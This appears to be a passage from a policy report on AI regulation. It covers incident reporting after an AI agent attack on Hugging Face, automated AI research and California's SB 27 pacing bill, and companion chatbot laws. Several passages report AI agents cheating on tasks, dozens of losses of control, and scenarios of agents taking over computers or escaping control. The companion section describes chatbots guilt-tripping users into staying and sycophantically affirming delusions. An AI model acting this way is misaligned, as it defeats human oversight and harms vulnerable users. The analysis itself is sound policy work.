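Even the 72-hour rule could have left Australia uninformed for 57 days, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Reporting rules therefore also need to require developers to monitor for incidents. Otherwise a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report, and a careful one looks worse by comparison. The rules should also specify who receives the reports. If OpenAI had sent its report to a national cyber agency with staff on duty, it would not have sat unread for a day and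 a half, and senior officials might have heard in less than nine days.

Liability would have had the least predictable effect. The Australian government could claim the cost of its investigation and repairs, but that amount would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. Damages are based on the harm that happened, so they are small for a near miss even when the next incident could be disastrous.

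### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that governments need no new law for agents, because existing law punishes carelessness, unauthorized access to computers and misleading claims about safety. The best test of this view so far is California's suit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which mentions AI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

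In its suit against OpenAI, California wants financial penalties and an order to stop the risky conduct. If the state wins, the ruling could set a standard of care for the whole industry without new legislation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This reply is a weak defense of OpenAI's own precautions, but it is a fair argument for a rule that covers every developer.

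The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also relying on existing powers. In October it demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, then testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can investigate conduct that harms consumers and may be unfair or deceptive (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). That power doesn't fit the summer's incidents well, because their known victims included a technology company and a foreign government. Deception cases also depend on what a company has promised, so a developer that promises little is less exposed to them.

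Computer-misuse laws are also hard to apply, because many require a person to have accessed a system intentionally or knowingly. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter a Medicare portal. Civil claims are easier. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though plaintiffs must still prove the other elements of their claims.

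The opposing view is that courts act too late. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena around the end of that month and sued in mid-November, about four months after the attack. That is quick for a large case, but a final judgment could take years, and OpenAI had already released newer models by then. OpenAI also quarantined the model, paused some training and tightened its monitoring within weeks, long before anyone could order it to. Publicity and the company's own alarm therefore probably did more in the short run than the prospect of a judgment.

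I find the lack of information more serious than the delay. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI has not yet had to answer those allegations in court. But if they are roughly right, the state is suing over more than 80 losses of control without knowing what happened in most of them. A reporting law would have routinely given officials that information from every developer.

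METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Its July investigation depended on OpenAI's invitation. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about future invitations.

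Liability can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents as evidence against the company, and other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count their own. A legislature could reduce the penalties for incidents that a company reports on time and raise them for those it hides, while leaving victims free to sue for their losses.

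## AI that speeds up AI research

A model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers also use such models to help build the next ones, which is called automated AI research. If each new model is better at research than the last, each can help produce its successor sooner. Researchers call the extreme version, in which AI does nearly all the work, recursive self-improvement.

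To improve a model, researchers think of a change to its design or training, code it, test it on small models, and use whatever works in the next large training run. AI can help at every step, by writing the code faster or by choosing experiments that waste less computation. Progress will not necessarily keep accelerating, because the easiest improvements come first, a company's supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run, and a large training run can take months. It will keep accelerating only if each model's added skill at research outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next improvement.

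Companies can do all of this without releasing a model, so a rule triggered by release can miss it entirely. Under California's SB 53, a company could use one unreleased model to build a second before it had to produce a release report. It would normally submit confidential summaries of internal use only every three months. Outsiders also underestimate the pace when they see only public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times when it included recent internal models.

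The main danger is loss of control. Faster progress leaves developers less time to test each model before it starts work on the next. A model that cheats on its tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might also cheat when it runs safety experiments or checks its successor's training. Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems." He thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months.

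### Is AI research already speeding up?

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

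Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

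METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

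The redactions matter because the published data has another plausible explanation, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and the company may have been late to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's speedup, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, but each company sped up only once. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

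Doubling the pace of progress would also require a surprisingly large speed-up in human work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computation and better methods. If each used to add one unit a year, the total was two. Doubling that to four while computation still adds one would require three units from better methods, so they would have to arrive three times as fast.

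Discovering better methods in turn takes both labor and computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labor × experimental computation)

Tripling the rate with the same computation takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range for this step is about four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is suggestively close to her estimate, but self-reports are poor evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge their own speed-up.

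In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower number is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, about seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the rate might differ on other text.

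A sevenfold change does not mean that AI made research seven times faster. On the forum LessWrong, gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Accumulated ordinary human work could therefore explain much of the sudden drop. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of OpenAI's capabilities show no matching change. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which might hide the improvement.

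*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research skill more directly. Models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments, so a model couldn't win just by writing better code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an advanced Nvidia H100 chip.

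The score measured how much experimental computation a model needed to match the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small. Since December 2025, the computation leading models need to reach a given result has halved about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their best results, measured by final score, has improved no faster than before, doubling every 14.6 months. The models also didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving, which is a large part of research.

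### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI plausibly explains the increase. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

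METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the earlier judgment concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the whole company.

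The evidence that Anthropic is moving faster is fairly strong and includes the company's own filing. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and nobody has shown that the acceleration will continue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, so legislators still have some time to act before people lose their role in AI research. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

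### Proposals to slow the process

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safeguards can keep up, without stopping development altogether.

Amodei took up the idea in September, proposing that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. He argued that an extra year or two would be useful now because today's models are capable enough to reveal the faults that researchers need to fix. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits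 to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

California has the most detailed proposal. On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion in a year on frontier research and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and advised one of the bill's sponsors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies.

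From April 1, 2027, SB 27 would cap the percentage of a company's computation that it could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The draft leaves the percentage blank. The state's emergency services office would adjust the cap every quarter, and from July 2027 it could also set a minimum for safety work.

A cap would slow research immediately, whether people or AI were doing it, but a growing company could meet a percentage cap more easily. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips for research and the cap is 40%. It could cut research by a third, or it could buy 50% more chips, use all the new ones to serve customers, and keep doing as much research as before. The leading companies are expanding quickly, so the office would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total amount. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that one OpenAI employee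 who supports other parts of the bill has doubts about percentage caps.

SB 27 would also impose a waiting period before a company could use a new model for frontier AI research. The period would run from the company's last change to the model's weights. During the wait, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. The bill doesn't specify how long the wait would be. Amodei has suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

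The TasteVal results give a rough idea of what such a wait would do. If research efficiency doubles every three months, a 90-day-old model is half as efficient as the newest one. If the newest model were 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, as Opus 5.5 was, the older one would still be slightly ahead of them, at about 1.15 times. The table shows how this result changes with the doubling time, counting 30 days to a month. TasteVal estimates a doubling time of three months for 2026, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The earlier doubling time was 14 months.

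| Efficiency doubles every | 60-day-old model, compared with newest | 90-day-old model, compared with newest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 44% | 29% |
| 3 months | 63% | 50% |
| 5 months | 76% | 66% |
| 14 months | 91% | 86% |

A company would therefore lose little progress to a waiting period when research was slow and much more when it was fast. This makes the rule useful against runaway acceleration, because legislators do not have to predict when the acceleration will come.

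The example treats the rate of doubling as fixed, but the rule would slow the research that produces the doubling and so delay later models. Suppose each model takes three months to build, needs its immediate predecessor's help, and doubles research efficiency. Without a wait, a company gets four generations in a year and a sixteenfold gain. A 90-day wait stretches each cycle to six months, which allows two generations and a fourfold gain. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

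The example also assumes that the rate of discovery depends only on the efficiency of experiments. In Cotra's simple model, halving that efficiency cuts the rate by only about 29%, because labor matters too. Finally, the example assumes that everyone obeys the rule and that no models are exempt.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A statute could require a named person to approve each major training run and any change that AI proposes to how the next model learns. People still play an important part in AI research, so the rule would add little burden today and would stop companies from gradually phasing them out.

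But approval can become a formality. If AI makes a researcher ten times as productive, work that once got an hour of review gets six minutes. Reviewers would have to focus on a few decisions, such as starting a large run or changing how AI agents are monitored. SB 27 would require regular reports on capabilities, computing use, and staff surveys about AI's help with research. The surveys are the weakest of these, for the reasons METR gave in May.

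**Limits on capability growth.** A direct speed limit restricts how fast AI improves, whether the improvement comes from AI, people or more chips, while the other controls limit what goes into research. From July 2027, SB 27 would let the emergency services office limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz reads this as including speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only after they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, rather than on a set date.

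A growth limit requires a reliable way to measure capability, and a limit on pretraining loss would miss what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models and might then advance suddenly once the limit rose. Adding a cap on research computation would reduce this problem, because companies would have less computation for that research.

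California legislators have also introduced stronger measures. SB 11 would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AB 1 would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and place outside evaluators at large developers. Another proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

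### Loopholes in SB 27

Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass, but they have also made some of the most detailed criticisms of it. They worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which they want legislators to remove or revise. Methods improve so quickly that a new model just under that threshold could be better at research than a larger one several months old. A company could then comply with the waiting period for its large models while using a new small one to do the research. If work with small models were also exempt from the cap on computation, the bill would be much less effective.

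The $1 billion test has a similar weakness, because it counts only spending on models above the same threshold. Developers could also avoid the rules by outsourcing research. A startup could buy access to a large developer's newest model, use it for AI research with no waiting period, and sell what it learned back to the developer. None of that computation would count toward the developer's cap. A legislature could count research that a developer pays for or later uses, but ideas also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs.

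Companies could also manipulate the accounting. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer with several kinds of chips could assign work to whichever ones made its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the reports would start only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the state could not audit companies itself in the meantime. The METR assessment suggests that even a cooperative company will resist verification. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computation between safety and capabilities.

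Civil penalties would be up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, per violation per day. The percentage is also blank. If legislators set it near zero, a company with tens of billions in revenue could treat the fine as a research expense.

### Competition and timing

Foreign competition is harder to fix by redrafting. Lifland and colleagues think, "quite optimistically," that SB 27 might gain a year or so. If American progress slipped by that much while Chinese developers, who are only months behind, kept their pace, the US could lose its lead. Amodei argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

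Amodei, who supports pacing, argues that a coordinated approach could gain time without giving up the American lead if the United States also keeps its chip export controls. Supporters also argue that a waiting period does not stop a company from selling its newest model, so customers lose nothing at first. They add that China's pace may depend partly on American progress, since developers learn from one another's published work and products. The case for a long delay depends heavily on how much Chinese developers would slow down, which is unknown.

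Competition among American companies is a better argument for a law than against one, because a common rule removes some of the pressure to keep up with rivals. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic does not intend to limit its pace alone and believes it would lose to rivals if they automated research and it didn't. In the survey of 272 experts, the race between developers also seemed the most responsive to mitigation of the five leading risks.

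The bill's April 1 start date is another problem. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature begins work in earnest on January 4, 2027, only 87 days earlier. California laws normally take effect the following January, so an April start would need a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a federal draft, not yet introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

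Even April might be late, since Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, sees an even chance of an AI researcher better than any human by May 2027. His colleagues put the even-chance date later that year. These forecasts are speculative, and the rival explanations for the recent evidence are a reason to doubt them. Lifland and colleagues reply that a delay would still leave more time for safety research and for federal or international agreements. A year ago, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now considers that risk worth taking.

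## Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that people use for an ongoing personal, emotional or romantic relationship. Companies such as Character.AI and Replika built their businesses on them, and many people use ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants this way. Companion chatbots may already be harming individuals, whereas automated AI research is dangerous mainly because of what it could lead to.

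### How these products might cause harm

A companion product usually gives the model a persona, with a name, a history and a way of speaking. The software stores facts from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, so the character seems to remember a user's exam or breakup. The model can also express affection convincingly, because it learned from a vast amount of human writing.

A company that sells subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting longer.

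People who find a chatbot easier than human company may see less of their friends and come to depend on the chatbot. Some Replika users came to believe that the chatbot had needs they had to meet, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). A chatbot trained to please may also agree with a user who thinks strangers are following him, whereas a friend would express doubt.

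The most serious failures involve suicidal users. A chatbot may miss the warning signs or respond in a way that makes things worse. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which companion chatbots encourage. A persona built for romance may also produce sexual content for a 13-year-old if the company doesn't know the user's age.

### What the trials found

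Randomized trials provide the best evidence of cause and effect, because the groups start out alike. OpenAI and MIT ran the best-known one in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the researchers paid each participant $100 and measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with standard questionnaires.

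People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But this is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which reports the trial in detail, describes loneliness as both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use, and the same may be true of problematic chatbot use.

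The effects of the assigned conditions are better evidence, and they were small and mixed. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so a law that steered chatbots away from personal subjects could make these users more dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helps or harms people.

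Other trials have found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults with mental health problems, Therabot, a chatbot researchers built for treatment and monitored closely, cut symptoms of depression by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective. A monitored therapy program is also very different from a romantic companion.

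The benefits of companionship may not last. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 people in Britain, using models adjusted to encourage a relationship with the user more or less strongly. After a month, they found no clear benefit to participants' social and mental health, and signs of attachment persisted even as people enjoyed the conversations less.

The participants in all of these trials were adults, but most of the new laws protect children. Few ethics boards would let researchers assign a 13-year-old to a romantic chatbot, so legislators must rely on weaker evidence for the group they worry about most. The evidence that chatbots worsen delusions is mainly case reports, which can't separate people whom a chatbot made ill from people who were already becoming ill when they talked to one.

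### How many teenagers, and how many people in crisis

A 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly, though James Steyer, who runs the group, said in a New York State Senate announcement that three in four teenagers use them. About a third of those surveyed had used one for social interaction, such as friendship or practicing conversation. In a Pew survey later that year, 64% of teenagers used some chatbot, but only 9% used the companion app Character.AI. Teenagers therefore probably find much of this companionship on general-purpose assistants, which a law limited to apps marketed as companions would not cover.

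OpenAI published the most useful company figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people a week

The first figure would be 1.5 million if the same percentage applied to a billion users.

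These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many people in crisis. Some of them will have received a helpline number and used it. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The system may also miss people who hide their intentions, and it doesn't count harms such as slowly losing touch with friends.

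OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave the response the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of people who got a bad answer. The company could compute that number from its own records, and a law could require it to do so.

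### The lawsuits

As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company. The most important ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

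The parties settled before anyone tested those conclusions at trial. They told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia dismissed the case permanently on October 15. Moen reports that three other family suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the public docket, so the case established little about what the company knew or whether its product caused the death.

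Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12 and is seeking a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A right to sue is worth less against a company that can't pay, which is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

States have also sued. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*) could not reproduce the behavior, but the company had added safeguards since the 2025 conversations in the complaint. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on October 14. No court had ruled on those suits when Moen compiled the record.

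Families have also sued OpenAI, including the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a similar suit by a mother. These complaints can show how a conversation went wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens, and they don't show what would have happened without the conversation.

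### Comparing the rules

California and New York have each passed two laws on companion chatbots. California's first, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. Its second, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law," is named after Raine, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. New York's first law, summarized in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025), took effect in November 2025, and its second is *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026). In Congress, the main proposal for a ban is the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

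| | Notice that it is AI | Suicide and self-harm | Age checks | Limits for minors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If users might be misled; always for known minors | Crisis protocol for all users | None | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Anyone injured by a violation |
| California SB 1119 | Repeated for children | Parent alert or direct helpline link in an emergency | Age signal from device or app store, or treat everyone as a child | One hour per session, two per day; no romance | Prosecutors and harmed children |
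| New York, 2025 law | At the start and every three hours | Crisis protocol for all users | None | None | Attorney general |
| New York, 2026 law | Chatbot may not pose as human | No promotion of self-harm | Required before offering restricted features | Twelve banned features | Attorney general |
| GUARD Act (pending) | For all users | Criminal penalties for soliciting self-harm | For all users | No AI companions | Government |

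SB 243 protects minors only if the operator knows they are minors, which gives companies a reason not to ask. SB 1119 removes that incentive by requiring operators to check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also requires operators to turn off long-term memory and push notifications for children by default. Only a parent can change those settings or the time limits.

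The time limits are easy to enforce, but they will affect few people and do little to stop a determined child. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about five minutes a day, although teenagers attached to a character may spend far longer. The two-hour limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, California's statute lets operators connect the child directly to a helpline instead of alerting parents, which matters for a teenager whose parents are the reason for the crisis. The statute also doesn't require an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. News reports simplified this rule. Lecher (2026), for example, wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators would have to alert parents.

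SB 1119 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but their replacements don't take effect until July 1. For six months, neither statute would require break reminders for minors or measures against sexual content. The legislature could close the gap with a short bill in January, if two-thirds of each house voted to have it take effect early.

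New York's 2026 law is broader in that it covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. It also bars chatbots from using what a minor said about mental health or other personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make emotional manipulation harder, but the rule has no exception for safety, so a chatbot might have to disregard that a teenager mentioned suicide the day before. California's limit on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe, and New York's attorney general should try to add the same exemption by regulation.

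The penalties are large by the standards of AI law. A California prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. SB 53 caps penalties for frontier developers at $1 million per violation. But children who sue under SB 1119 can recover only their actual damages, while SB 243 guarantees at least $1,000 per violation. Independent audits start by 2029, and operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps.

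Federal action is less certain. The GUARD Act was still awaiting a Senate vote in late June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's online safety in August, some of which cover chatbots, but that they conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless." Senators have also proposed milder rules, such as the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and parental control.

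In September 2025, the FTC opened a study of companion chatbots, separate from its later inquiries into frontier safety incidents. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they protect children. The study has no specific law enforcement purpose, and the FTC does not seem to have published any findings yet. The study is valuable because it collects information that only the companies have, so a legislature that wants better evidence should press the FTC to publish the results.

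Other governments rely more on general laws. The EU AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age. It does not require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, and it sets no minimum age for using them. Privacy law has had more effect so far. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages.

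Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but not others, and in February 2026 the government promised to close the gap. Since March 2026, Australia's enforceable industry codes have required companion services to check users' ages before exposing them to sexual or self-harm content. China's internet regulator went furthest on crises, with a December 2025 draft that would have required a human to take over when a user clearly expressed suicidal intent. The draft would also have required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion.

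### Privacy, speech and lonely people

The GUARD Act would require age verification for everyone who uses an AI chatbot, K-12 Dive reported. Adults would have to prove their age to a service that may hold their most private conversations, and a leak linking those conversations to a passport would be far worse than most data breaches. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State similarly objected that an earlier version of New York's law amounted to age checks for everyone.

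The enacted laws partly address this objection. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data immediately. California lets a company rely on an age bracket from the phone or app store, so it doesn't need to check a document. Both are better than the GUARD Act's approach. But a shared family tablet may send the wrong age, and an adult who can't or won't prove their age will get the children's version.

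Age checks also don't protect users' conversations. Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the question of what a buyer may do with its users' chats. Starting in July 2027, SB 1119 will ban operators from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, but that may be too late for this sale.

*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the bill violates free speech and excludes parents. Supreme Court rulings give both sides some support. The Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Rules against sexual content for minors therefore have the strongest legal basis.

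New York's bans on flattery and on outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions look more vulnerable, because they regulate what a chatbot may express. California's default settings for memory and notifications look more like rules on product design, the category that Judge Conway was willing to treat as a product. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no higher court will review it.

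The strongest humanitarian objection to restrictions is that they could take support away from isolated people. ITIF suggests that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports are sincere, but the survey had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. Legislators who consider deaths allegedly caused by chatbots should still consider these reports as well.

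This is more an argument against banning companions than against regulating them. A crisis protocol or a rule against guilt-tripping users who want to leave takes nothing away from a lonely teenager. A ban for everyone under 18 would cut off a 17-year-old who has nobody else to talk to, and might send them to an offshore app with no protections. For such reasons, Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Parental controls help children less when their parents are absent or hostile, so default settings matter most for those children.

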